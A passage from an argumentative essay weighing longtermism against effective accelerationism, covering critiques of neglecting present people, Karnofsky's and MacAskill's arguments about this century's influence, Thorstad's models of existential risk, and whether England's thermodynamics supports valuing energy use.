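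Critics usually accuse longtermism of neglecting people alive today. Torres compares Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ future people with the 1.3 billion who now live in multidimensional poverty, which is measured by health, education and living standards. If every possible life counts equally, the living barely affect the total. Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), warns that such reasoning could justify almost any means of reducing the risk of extinction. She is especially angry about how MacAskill and Ord treat climate change. In her view, they make it seem less urgent by asking whether it would kill everyone, when it is already killing and displacing people who did little to cause it.

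Crary, a philosopher at the New School, doesn't think better numbers would help. Longtermists assume that they can measure welfare from what Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". She argues that no one can see injustice from that distance, because seeing it requires knowing how particular institutions came to harm particular groups. She therefore rejects as empty the debate about whether creating happy people is good, along with all the calculations that depend on the answer.

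Crary is right that a formula such as pvT doesn't record who wronged whom. But counting is still useful. A health ministry with a limited supply of vaccine has to estimate how many lives each plan would save, and it can also ask which groups it has neglected. Crary writes only about longtermism, and her objection doesn't fit the accelerationists neatly. Verdon measures civilization in watts, which is even more remote from people's lives than counting happy lives. But he and Andreessen make a complaint similar to hers when they attack central planners for knowing too little about local circumstances.

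Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist, makes the same criticism in his 2025 book, *More Everything Forever*. According to Manuel Del Río Rodríguez's summary, Becker thinks that dangers such as nuclear war and climate change are mainly political, and that people who expect technology to solve them are mistaken. He also objects that once longtermists label a threat existential, no lesser threat can outweigh it.

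That isn't quite right, as a reader replied below the summary on the EA Forum. A disaster that most people survived could still damage humanity's long-term prospects. If it destroyed a tenth as much value as extinction but was ten times as likely, it would count equally. Longtermists who accept this can't dismiss extreme climate change merely because someone would survive it. Becker's point still holds for suffering that doesn't affect the distant future, which counts for almost nothing in the longtermist calculation.

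Brennan offers several replies to the charge of neglect. Anyone who supported early action on climate change was already making sacrifices for people not yet born. Large effective altruist funders spread their money between present and future causes because the best opportunities in any one area run out. Most people who worry about AI expect it within decades, so they aren't ignoring the poor for the sake of a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan even thinks longtermism makes climate change more important. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe at one in a thousand, and Brennan says a longtermist who took only that risk into account should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes.

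These replies show that longtermists needn't neglect the present, but some may do so anyway. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of this worry in 2025, in three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI's existential dangers became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The results are reassuring about public opinion, but they don't show whether foundations or legislatures with limited money and time have moved some of it away from present problems.

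In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres also says the most obvious example of the damage effective altruism has done is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor who committed an enormous fraud. Brennan answers that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement includes people who do evil things. Crary, who also criticizes the movement, considers such suspicions of fraud a minor issue. She thinks the corruption lies in a philosophy that lets rich donors see themselves as saviours without asking how they became rich.

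In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026) worries more about power than neglect. Some of her colleagues dislike the acronym, and she is happy to use other names, including Becker's "ideology of technological salvation". She calls the worldview technofascism and divides it into an "AI cult" and the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic movement named after an essay by Land. She believes its billionaire followers want to automate away human labour and replace democracy with their own rule. Torres goes further in *Jacobin* (2025), arguing that many of them would accept the replacement of biological humans altogether.

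Maréchal's main example is Musk, who she says has spread disinformation, tried to buy elections and helped to destroy foreign aid programmes that saved lives. Even if all of that is true, it is weak evidence about the other people she groups with him. Effective altruists have long paid for malaria nets and other help of the kind those programmes provided, and Verdon opposes the kind of concentrated power she fears.

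## Does this century decide the cosmic future?

People who believe that the distant future matters more than anything else also tend to believe that people alive today have special power over it, though the first belief doesn't require the second. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) reported his impression that many longtermists he knew would put the chance that this is the most influential century ever above 30 per cent. Accelerationists rarely offer probabilities, but Verdon told Fridman that "we're at a fork in the road", where one path leads up the Kardashev scale and the other means giving up all of AI's benefits.

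### The most important century

The best-known case for this belief comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy. In 2021 he wrote a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, arguing that this could be the most important century in history. His argument combines four claims:

- **The galaxy looks empty.** Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, relies on a 2018 paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, which suggests that intelligent life is extremely rare. If astronomers found signs of it elsewhere he would become much more doubtful, because whatever had stopped other species from spreading would probably stop us too.
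- **Settlement looks possible.** Spacecraft could carry robots that mine other planets and build computers and settlements there. At the speed of a fast present-day spacecraft, reaching the edge of the galaxy would take about 1.4 billion years, and he expects the real figure to be far lower.
- **AI could bring it forward.** AI systems that automate scientific research could compress a very long period of progress into a few decades.
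- **The result could last.** Whoever runs the expansion might be able to fix the settlements' values for billions of years, for instance by housing digital people in virtual worlds that reset themselves whenever society starts to change.

The claim about AI depends on a feedback loop. For most of history, as Karnofsky explains in Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. A couple of hundred years ago the loop broke, because people began to use extra wealth to live better instead of having more children. AI could restore it, since a company can spend its profits on more AI researchers. In a simple version, the growth rate of an economy of size Y is proportional to Y itself:

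dY/dt = aY²

Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes 10 and the one after that 5, and the total never exceeds 40 years. A real economy would run into physical limits long before it became infinite, but Karnofsky's argument only requires enormous growth within the century. Verdon told Fridman that he doubts AI will take off this way and expects "one big exponential", in which the doubling time stays the same.

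Even ordinary economic growth can't last on a cosmic timescale, so today's rapid growth must be a brief episode. *This could be the most important century*, from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, notes that the world economy grew by less than 0.1 per cent a year for most of history and has grown by over 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution. At 2 per cent, 10,000 years of growth would multiply the economy by 10⁸⁶. MacAskill calculates that this would amount to 10¹⁹ of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy.

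Karnofsky also considers what follows if he is wrong about the timing. Even if humanity needs another 500 or 100,000 years to begin settling the galaxy, he argues, the delay would be less than a pixel wide on a chart of the galaxy's history, and people alive now would still be among the first of an immense number. He is right, but this shows only that we live in an unusual era. The claim that this century is special depends on the forecast about AI, because if settlement starts in the year 102,000, the people of 2026 probably have very little say in it.

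He is less confident that we will fill the galaxy than his title suggests. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity and its descendants never will, whether because it proves impossible, because nobody wants to, because we die out first or for some other reason. He only says it would be strange to be nearly certain that they won't. He also points out that an AI that destroyed humanity might go on to settle the galaxy itself.

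He also doesn't claim that filling the galaxy would be good. He writes, "I am not advocating excitement or glee," and worries that expansion could prevent other life from ever emerging. The resulting civilization could be a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between. He says people who find a billion-dollar business idea are right to rush at it, but the thought of living in the most important century makes him "somewhat want to vomit" and then sit down and think. Many well-meant actions could make things worse, so he recommends doing whatever seems good on almost any view and preparing for better opportunities. Verdon and Musk draw a far more cheerful lesson from a similar picture of the future.

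### How soon such AI might arrive

In 2021 Karnofsky thought that AI able to automate science would more likely than not arrive by 2100. In Cold Takes, he explains that he based this partly on a comparison with the human brain. No AI model had yet performed even 1 per cent as many computations as a brain, but he expected training brain-sized models to become affordable within the century. AI researchers gave similar forecasts in a survey. He admitted that AI forecasting was not an established field and that there was no expert consensus like the one on climate change. Many forecasters now expect such AI much sooner.

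Karnofsky's argument allows until 2100, so these forecasters could be wrong by decades without weakening it. But the timing bears on only one of his four claims. People could build an AI that outperforms every living chemist and still not know whether a civilization can remain stable for a billion years.

The philosopher Peter Singer, writing for Project Syndicate, accepts that Karnofsky could be right but worries about what people would do with the idea. His example is Marx, who never imagined the terror that Lenin and Stalin would justify by pointing to communism as the goal of history. Singer therefore favours ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people now, and suggests that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve the far future as almost anything else. That suggestion was more persuasive in 2021. If AI overtakes human experts within a few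 years, a child who starts school now will still be in school when it happens. Asking whether a measure also helps people now is still a useful way to choose among AI policies, because stopping AI-assisted cyberattacks or pandemics would help people alive today whether or not this century turns out to be special.

### Inevitable, or at a fork in the road?

According to Mother Jones, fans of e/acc consider faster innovation both a moral good and "an inevitability". Verdon and bayeslord encourage this reading in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* by arguing that physics favours growth. If growth is inevitable, people this century can hasten the outcome but can't change it. Yet in the same list they call trying to preserve civilization in its current state a "recipe for catastrophic failure". Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025)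 objects to both claims, that progress is inevitable and that humanity must "accelerate or die". The claims are also hard to reconcile, because a warning against stopping progress is unnecessary if progress can't be stopped.

Some older accelerationists took inevitability more seriously than Verdon, who tells people to start companies. Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017) defends a version of accelerationism whose supporters reject political programmes and ask people to acknowledge "the inevitable dissolution of things".

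Verdon could resolve this in several ways. The most natural is to say that physics only sets the odds. He told Fridman that the future will be "better and grander statistically, and we can make it so". Life might tend to spread wherever it can even if any particular civilization fails, just as salmon do very well as a species although most of their eggs die. This seems closest to what Verdon believes, since he thinks life is rare and that a civilization that stops growing will die. It also makes this century important. But he could then no longer take comfort from physics, because a tendency to grow that can't rescue a civilization that slows down can't rescue one that builds something lethal either.

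He could instead say that growth is certain but no one is guaranteed a place in it. In the Fridman interview he described a choice between joining the acceleration and being left behind to go back to the forest. "Accelerate or die" then makes sense as advice to a company or a country, because its rivals will carry on without it. It doesn't work as advice to humanity as a whole if the galaxy is as empty as Karnofsky thinks, because humanity would have no rivals.

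A third possibility is that only the timing is undecided. The founders write in the *Notes* that they want to "accelerate the advent" of the process's end state, as if it would arrive anyway. In that case, slowing down would only delay it. A century's delay would lose one part in 10 million of a future lasting a billion years. On Bostrom's figures, that is still 10³⁸ lives, but it would hardly decide the cosmic future.

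Verdon's idea of hyperstition suggests another answer. If belief in a better future makes it more likely, talk of inevitability might be a way to recruit people, much as Marxists organized hard for a revolution they considered certain. This may work, but a future that depends on people believing in it isn't inevitable.

Studio Dirt describes an early e/acc text in which markets and technology are guaranteed to evolve beyond human comprehension, but the survival of consciousness depends on building "systems of stewardship". Many longtermists would agree. They too expect someone to build powerful AI, and want to influence whether anyone is around to enjoy the result.

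Verdon's belief that the world is too chaotic to predict makes the question harder. In a chaotic system, a small difference δ grows to roughly δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is a positive constant. After enough time, a sneeze today could change who is alive and what they do. Every century would then decide the cosmic future, but nobody could deliberately steer it, because nobody could tell which choices would help.

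### The most influential people ever?

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) similarly distinguishes influential times from pivotal ones. A time is influential if people then can do an unusual amount of expected good by spending a given sum directly. If a hunter-gatherer could have changed all of history but didn't know it, they lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. MacAskill takes the phrase "hinge of history" from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought humanity was entering its "most dangerous and decisive period".

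He asks partly because the answer affects whether to spend money now or save it. Money invested at 5 per cent above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so someone who cares equally about all generations should consider saving it for people who will know more. Spending it now makes sense if the present offers opportunities that later generations won't have.

There are two main reasons to think this century decides the cosmic future. On the "time of perils" view, named after a phrase of Carl Sagan's, technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself, but the danger will fall once we learn to manage it. On the "value lock-in" view, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the goals of the first superintelligent AI could determine how the universe's resources are used forever.

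MacAskill doubts both, starting from how unlikely it is for anyone to be so special. If humanity settles just 0.1 per cent of the Milky Way's stars, there could be 10²⁴ people to come. Before looking at any evidence, the chance of being among the million most influential is

10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

which is about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only 10¹⁴ people to come, it is one in 100 million. Evidence can overcome a low starting probability, by the rule

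odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

Raising the probability of a claim from one in 100 million to one in ten takes evidence that is about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For a barely significant result in a clinical trial, that factor is about three. The arguments for a hinge of history are informal, and MacAskill doesn't see how they could be millions of times stronger evidence than a well-run trial.

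He also finds the conclusion fishy. If you shuffle a pack of cards and then deal them in perfect order, you should suspect that you didn't really shuffle them, because that is a much better explanation than luck. Likewise, people who conclude that they live at the most important moment ever should suspect their reasoning. His example is Li Si, an adviser in ancient China who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his neighbours because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was partly right, since Qin did unify China, and emperors ruled there, with interruptions, until 1912. But the dynasty he was trying to establish lasted only about 15 years.

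MacAskill then argues that an educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that people of other religions mattered less, would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it. Our descendants will probably know more than we do and have better values, so perhaps we should leave our money to them.

He concedes that the present is unusual in two ways. Civilization is small and confined to one planet, so each person has a larger share of influence over it, and technology is advancing exceptionally fast. If dangerous inventions decide the future, people are most likely to discover them in a period like ours. He concludes that the most influential people may well live in the next few thousand years, but he sees no strong reason to think they are alive today.

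### What the low starting probability leaves out

The best reply is that MacAskill has assumed humanity will survive, which is what people are worried about. When Parfit made the hinge-of-history claim, he meant that survival was in doubt. In MacAskill's version, we are among the most influential people *out of an astronomical number who will ever live*. Mogensen (2022) observes in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that if we knew this to be true, we could stop worrying about extinction, because it implies that humanity will survive for a very long time.

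Once survival is in doubt, the calculation changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coin toss decides whether humanity has one century left or a million. The average is about 500,000 centuries, and it is tempting to conclude that this one has a chance of one in 500,000 of being the most influential of those remaining. But if the coin lands the wrong way, this century is the only one left. The correct chance is

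½ × 1 + ½ × (1 / 1,000,000) ≈ ½

If N is the number of centuries left, MacAskill's critics want to use the average of 1/N, which can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of N. MacAskill puts the chance that any particular person is among the million most influential people at one in a million trillion. Mogensen calculates that if there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation is the last, this figure is too low by at least 13 orders of magnitude, and the chance is about one in 77,000. The chance that the generation as a whole is the most influential of those remaining is at least 10 per cent.

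Being the most influential generation only because extinction leaves no later ones means little, unless the people alive could have prevented the extinction and a long, good future would have followed. So Mogensen's reply answers an objection to the belief that ours is the most influential generation, but doesn't show that the belief is true.

MacAskill's argument from history has problems too, because it requires people today to be more influential than everyone who came before, and he says we should distrust claims of that kind. His advice to save is also hard to apply to AI. A donor who has found no good project can reasonably invest for later, but if several companies are about to build a system that might take permanent control, investing will not delay the decision.

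Toby Ord proposed a different starting probability that makes early people more likely to be influential. MacAskill replied that Ord's approach would have led people to expect the most influential generation to be in the past. MacAskill seems right that the case for the present being unusually influential has to come from evidence about this century, above all about AI. Since 2020, that evidence has grown much stronger on how soon powerful AI could arrive, but it is still weak on whether the effects will be permanent.

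### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's comparison of safety with speed assumes that a civilization that gets through the present danger will go on to enjoy a future of enormous length. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad asks what happens if the danger continues. Suppose each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity completes this century with probability 1 − r, the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

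v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 10 per cent per century, the sum is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Humanity can expect to survive nine full centuries, or ten counting the one in which catastrophe strikes. That is about a thousand years, compared with the billion years in Bostrom's more modest estimate.

Suppose people eliminate all existential risk for this century, and the risk then returns to 10 per cent per century. Even this unprecedented achievement would raise the expected number of completed centuries only from nine to ten. In general, if each century has value v, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds fv to the expected value of the future, however high the risk was to begin with.

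Even so, there is an excellent reason to fund safety work. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. With a constant total risk of 10 per cent per century and 10 billion lives per century, that saves 10⁻⁵ × 10 × 10¹⁰ = 10⁶ lives in expectation, or 0.1 lives per $100. This would be four times the 0.025 lives that malaria bednets save for the same money, but far below Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of a trillion lives per $100.

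Longtermists can object that later centuries will be worth more if people settle space. Settlers who travelled outwards in all directions at a constant speed would fill a volume that grows with the cube of time. If value grew that way from now on, then by Thorstad's formula, lowering this century's risk from 10 to 9 per cent would be worth 541 present centuries instead of a tenth of one. The gain shrinks if settlement starts late, and Thorstad doubts that people would expand so single-mindedly.

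Accelerationists face the same problem. With growth of 2 per cent a year and a risk of 10 per cent per century, humanity would have a 72 per cent chance of lasting the 310 years to Sagan's Type I and a 21 per cent chance of lasting the 1,460 years to Type II. Crossing the galaxy takes at least 100,000 years even at the speed of light, and the chance of surviving that long is less than one in 10⁴⁵. Humanity would therefore almost certainly not reach Type III unless the risk fell a very long way.

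So both sides need something like the time of perils hypothesis, the hypothesis that risk is high now but will soon drop and stay low. The table shows the value of lowering this century's risk from 10 to 9 per cent, calculated with Thorstad's formula and measured in units of the present century's value. The calculation assumes that value per century stays constant.

| Risk per century once the perils end | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
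|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (they never end) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 39 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9,000 | 3,900 | 57 |

The value becomes astronomical only towards the bottom left, where the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. In Thorstad's comparison, if you had a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, followed by a long and happy life, you would do almost anything to survive it. If you faced the same daily chance for a whole year, you would do better to enjoy the time you had.

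A second paper, Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), applies this to Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives. That reduction is less trivial than it sounds, because Bostrom is describing the chance of surviving for a billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep existential risk to about one in 500,000 per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent.

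Other dangers also reduce the value of removing any single one. One estimate put the cost of preventing biological catastrophes at about 13 cents per year of life saved in the most favourable case. When Thorstad added a total risk of 20 per cent per century from all causes, the cost rose to $50, because many of the people saved from a pandemic would soon die of something else.

Sagan and Ord hope that risk will fall and stay low because humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how this would cut the risk by a factor of thousands. He calculates that even a world government acting for everybody would have at most about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as a country with 5 per cent of the world's people. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, but his model links danger to consumption, whereas most of the feared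 risks come from new technology. Settling space would help with asteroids much sooner than with AI. These objections show that longtermists have assumed a remarkable improvement and given rather little evidence for it, though they don't show that risk will stay high.

Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the most important possibility here, that AI itself could end the time of perils. AI might do this by putting civilization under a single authority able to prevent every later catastrophe. A longtermist who believes that today's risk is high, and wants to keep the astronomical estimates of the future's value, has good reason to hope for something like this. But Verdon's greatest fear is a single dominant AI. Risk might fall in other ways, for instance if many AI systems guarded against one another, or eventually if people lived around stars too far apart for one disaster to reach them all.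 However, nobody has yet shown that such arrangements could reduce the risk to one in a million per century, or keep it there for the millions of years required for the argument to hold.

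## Is using more energy good in itself?

Even if people alive today could determine the cosmic future, they would still have to decide what would make it good. Bostrom opened his 2003 paper by lamenting the free energy that stars release into empty space, and Verdon and bayeslord, the founders of e/acc, want civilization to collect it. But Bostrom wants the energy only for the lives it could support. If a machine captured all of a star's light and nobody was better off, he would have to count that light as wasted too. Verdon and bayeslord think nature is already moving toward capturing more energy, and that people should follow it.

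The founders of e/acc are less clear about what the energy is for. Early in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they say that matter adapts to capture free energy and "convert it to more entropy", which roughly means dispersing it as heat. When they later describe e/acc's aims, they say that civilization converts free energy "to utility" instead. A heater in an empty warehouse turns electricity into entropy just as well as a hospital does, but it is much less useful. The physics behind the *Notes*, which the founders take from Jeremy England, concerns only heat and entropy.

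### Heat and irreversibility

England developed his theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, building on a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine filming some molecules as they rearrange themselves, then playing the film backwards. Crooks's result gives the odds of the backward version happening for real:

(chance of backward) / (chance of forward) = e^(−Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat released on the way forward, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The product kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random motion. If the molecules release 10 kT of heat, the backward version is about 22,000 times less likely than the forward one. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, uses billiards as an example. Friction slows the balls by warming the cloth, and reversing the shot would require the cloth's atoms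 to give all that heat back at the right moments.

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, extended this to changes such as one bacterium becoming two. If p is the chance that the change undoes itself in the same amount of time, then

Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(1/p)

where Q is now the average heat released and ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy. As *Origins of Life* (2017) explains, the more irreversible a process is, the more entropy it must produce at a minimum.

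England applied this to the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which can divide every 20 minutes. To undo a division, one bacterium would have to break down into the food it came from. England estimated how unlikely that is from how slowly the bacterium's 1.6 billion protein bonds break by themselves, and concluded that a division must release at least about 85 kT of heat per bond. The real figure is 220, less than three times the minimum. He also calculated that a simple RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour has to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole. The reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts much longer, so the same reaction would need 16 and couldn't happen.

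In these calculations, copying unavoidably produces heat, but a bacterium doesn't copy itself any better by wasting more energy. England was struck by how little energy *E. coli* wastes.

The mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived England's relation by another route. In *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), he judged that it rests on "serious physical ideas" and noted that a replicator that releases more heat could potentially grow faster. This is the reading most favorable to e/acc, but it describes only what physics permits, and a replicator can also release more heat without growing faster.

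Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts England's general method but rejects the usual interpretation of this result. England's formula compares growth with its exact reverse, in which a bacterium turns back into broth. Real bacteria die in other ways, and no general law ties the rate of dying to the heat released in growing. If the actual death rate of *E. coli* is used, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 kT for the whole bacterium, less than a cell gets from a single molecule of its chemical fuel, ATP. The true figure is more than 40 billion times higher, so the formula hardly constrains it.

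### Dissipative adaptation

The paper that the *Notes* rely on most came two years later. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a system on which some outside force keeps doing work, and ask which of two outcomes it is more likely to reach in a given time. With some simplifying assumptions, they get

ln(p₁/p₂) = Δln Ω + ln(r₁/r₂) + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of the two outcomes and each Δ is the value for outcome 1 minus the value for outcome 2. An outcome is more likely if:

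- it covers more microscopic arrangements (Ω), which usually means it is more disordered
- the system could more easily go back from it (r), because a low barrier makes travel easier in both directions
- the system releases more heat on average on the way there (Ψ)
- the amount of heat varies less from one route to another (Φ)

A toy model shows the effect of heat. A particle sits in the middle of three states in a row, with equal barriers on either side, so it is equally likely to jump left or right. Then an outside force makes the left-hand state and its barrier rise and fall together. The particle mostly jumps left when the barrier is low. The left-hand state is then low too, so the particle releases heat as it drops into it, whereas a jump to the right releases none. When a leftward jump is most likely, the ratio of the leftward rate to the rightward rate is e^ΔΨ, where ΔΨ is the heat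 released by the leftward jump in units of kT. If that jump releases 5 kT, it is about 150 times as likely as a rightward one.

In a second model, the particle can cross either of two barriers that move out of step. The average heat released is zero however large the barriers' swings are, but larger swings make the heat less predictable and the crossing slower. Perunov and colleagues therefore say that simply maximizing the average heat "is not predicted to correspond to a likely outcome".

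They also simulated a simple chemical mixture driven at a chosen frequency, and that frequency determined where the mixture came to resonate most strongly. They compared this with an experiment in which tiny silver rods, assembling under coloured light, became tuned to the colour. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) cites two 2017 simulation studies, both co-written by England, in which driven systems organized themselves into states that depended on how they had previously released energy.

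These results are interesting because none of this matter has genes or parents. Perunov and colleagues suggest that sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes may form in a similar way. But they argue only that it is plausible to extend the results from toy models to complicated systems, and they don't claim that matter tends towards intelligence, that the universe has a goal or that anyone should release more heat.

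### Does the universe favour intelligence?

Verdon and bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. England's work does contain an exponential, but it applies only when everything else is equal. Perunov and colleagues had to choose the barriers in their toy model specially to meet that condition. In a real system, disorder or a high barrier can easily outweigh the effect of the heat released.

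*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics and tries to use it to predict where life will appear. A tree turns sunlight into heat, but bare soil in its place would too, so the heat gives little reason to expect a tree. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth and radiates it back into space, yet nothing lives there. Whether life appears depends on chemistry, which enters the formula through quantities that nobody can calculate for a planet. The theory also covers only systems that receive work from outside, which the universe as a whole does not, as far as anyone knows.

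The same point applies to a Dyson sphere, which would absorb sunlight emitted at about 5,800 kelvin and release the energy as heat at perhaps 300 kelvin. Since the entropy that radiation carries is proportional to its power divided by its temperature, the sphere would raise the Sun's entropy output about 19-fold. A thick shell of dust at 300 kelvin would do the same, so thermodynamics gives no reason to prefer a civilization to dust.

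If entropy were the aim, black holes would be better than both. The LessWrong essay cites a 2010 estimate implying that supermassive black holes contain about 10²⁵ times as much entropy as all the stars, so the quickest way to raise the total is to throw matter into one. Accelerationists can fairly answer that they want to capture and use energy, not just disperse it, but then England's work on heat no longer supports their goal.

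Physics does offer one link to intelligence, though it comes from efficiency. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* uses this inequality:

(information kept about the past) − (information that helps predict the future) ≤ (energy wasted) / kT

A system that stores useless information about its surroundings has to waste energy, so a system with a memory can be efficient only if what it remembers helps it predict. The paper argues that the second law of thermodynamics pushes matter towards this kind of efficiency. This is probably the best physical support for the e/acc view that minds are a natural development, but it falls far short of explaining a brain, and a system that remembers nothing, such as a rock, also avoids this waste.

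England's formula also doesn't imply that faster is better. It gives the chances of different outcomes in a fixed time, and it favours a steady release of heat over an erratic one. Fluctuations in the heat from a chemical mixture have nothing to do with differences between start-ups, so this is not an argument against e/acc, whose founders want as much variance as possible. But the founders make the same kind of leap when they apply the physics of driven molecules to markets.

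### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics were right and matter did tend towards ever greater use of energy, that wouldn't by itself give anyone a reason to help it along. In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from describing how things are to saying what people ought to do, without explaining the step. Nature also tends to kill infants, as the LessWrong essay points out, and people have worked hard to stop it. Verdon told Fridman that life is "a sort of fire" that seeks out free energy. Real fires do this very well, but a library releases far more heat when it burns than when people read in it, so using more energy doesn't by itself make an outcome better.

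*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) asks whether to halt the growth of computing and answers with "an unequivocal no", because, it argues, growth in complexity is one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe". An imperative can be something that must happen or something that people must do, so the word can hide the step from one to the other. If growth must happen, nobody needs to recommend it, and if people could halt it, physics hasn't settled whether they should.

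Verdon compared thermodynamics to gravity in the Fridman interview. He said gravity applies to people whether or not they believe in it, and that e/acc is only pointing out what is true and plotting a course from there. He is right that a plan that ignores physics will fail. But engineers who build lifts and aeroplanes use the laws of gravity to calculate how much force they need, not to decide where to go.

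Verdon has a better answer in his argument from survival, which he summed up for Fridman as "grow or die". Set out in full, it is:

1. Conscious life is precious and ought to survive.
2. It will survive only if civilization keeps growing.
3. So civilization ought to keep growing.

This argument starts with a value that most people share, so it avoids the mistake Hume described. Physics is needed only to support the second premise, and some of that support is sound. Every living thing needs a supply of free energy, and a civilization with more power could deflect asteroids and survive disasters that would destroy a weaker one.

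But needing energy doesn't mean needing ever more of it. An adult human body runs on about 100 watts for decades without growing. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* warns that changing surroundings erase systems that stop adapting, which is reasonable, but a species or a company can adapt by using less energy. Energy is also a means in this argument, so if some kind of growth threatened conscious life, the first premise would be a reason to stop that growth. Verdon would then disagree with longtermists mainly about the facts, such as whether fast growth makes survival more likely.

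An accelerationist could also deny that anyone avoids Hume's problem. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) defends a "thermoethics", in which thermodynamics guides what people value, and argues that "the real issue is how to commit the naturalistic fallacy", not whether to commit it. This argument has some merit, since many utilitarians think pleasure is good partly because every creature that can feel it seems to want it, which is also a fact about nature. But unlike pain, which is bad for the animal that feels it, unused starlight isn't bad for anyone. The book also concedes that in a crisis it is hard to tell whether a system is heading for destruction or for a better form of organization. This means thermoethics isn't much help with AI, which might cause such a crisis.

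### A measure that nobody can game?

Verdon's other reason for counting energy is practical. He told Fridman that energy is an objective quantity that "cannot be gamed". He reasonably objects that economic output, by contrast, depends on the shifting value of money, and that pursuing happiness leads to slot machines and drugs.

But energy use is easy to game as a measure of progress, even though physicists can measure it precisely. A government that switched on 200 million one-kilowatt heaters in a desert would add 2 × 10¹¹ watts, or 1 per cent, to humanity's power use. That is twice what Musk's satellites would add in the first year of full launches, and it would do nobody any good. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a LessWrong post about Verdon's argument with an AI safety advocate, makes this objection using Goodhart's law, the idea that people who optimize a stand-in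 for what they want may get the stand-in instead.

### Two civilizations with equal power

Two imaginary civilizations each capture all the light of a Sun-like star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. In the first, 4 × 10²² people use 10 kilowatts each, and nearly all of them have friends, interesting work and lives they are glad to live. The second has the same number of machines, equally clever and busy. They mine asteroids, write reports and build more machines, but feel nothing.

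Both civilizations are at Type II, with K ≈ 2.06 on Sagan's formula. If the second used 1 per cent more power, it would rank higher. Kardashev would have had no problem with this ranking, because an astronomer looking for waste heat couldn't tell the two apart and wouldn't need to. It's a problem only for people who use the scale to decide what to aim for.

A longtermist who cares about welfare would choose the first civilization even if it had only a billionth of the power, because it could still support 40 trillion people, while the second would have nobody whose life could go well. Someone who values knowledge or beauty for its own sake might find some worth in the second, but few would think the two equal.

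Verdon's measure, the total intelligence of a civilization, doesn't distinguish them either, because the machines are as intelligent as the people. Yet he seems to share the ordinary reaction. He spoke to Fridman of "the preciousness of consciousness in our universe", and a commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports him as saying that a world with less consciousness would have lower value. If so, he doesn't value energy or intelligence for its own sake, and he needs a reason to expect consciousness to grow along with them.

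### Would unconscious intelligence lose?

In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord propose that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence passes a certain threshold. They tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligence because it would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage". If they are right, conscious rivals would outcompete the second civilization before it could capture a star's energy.

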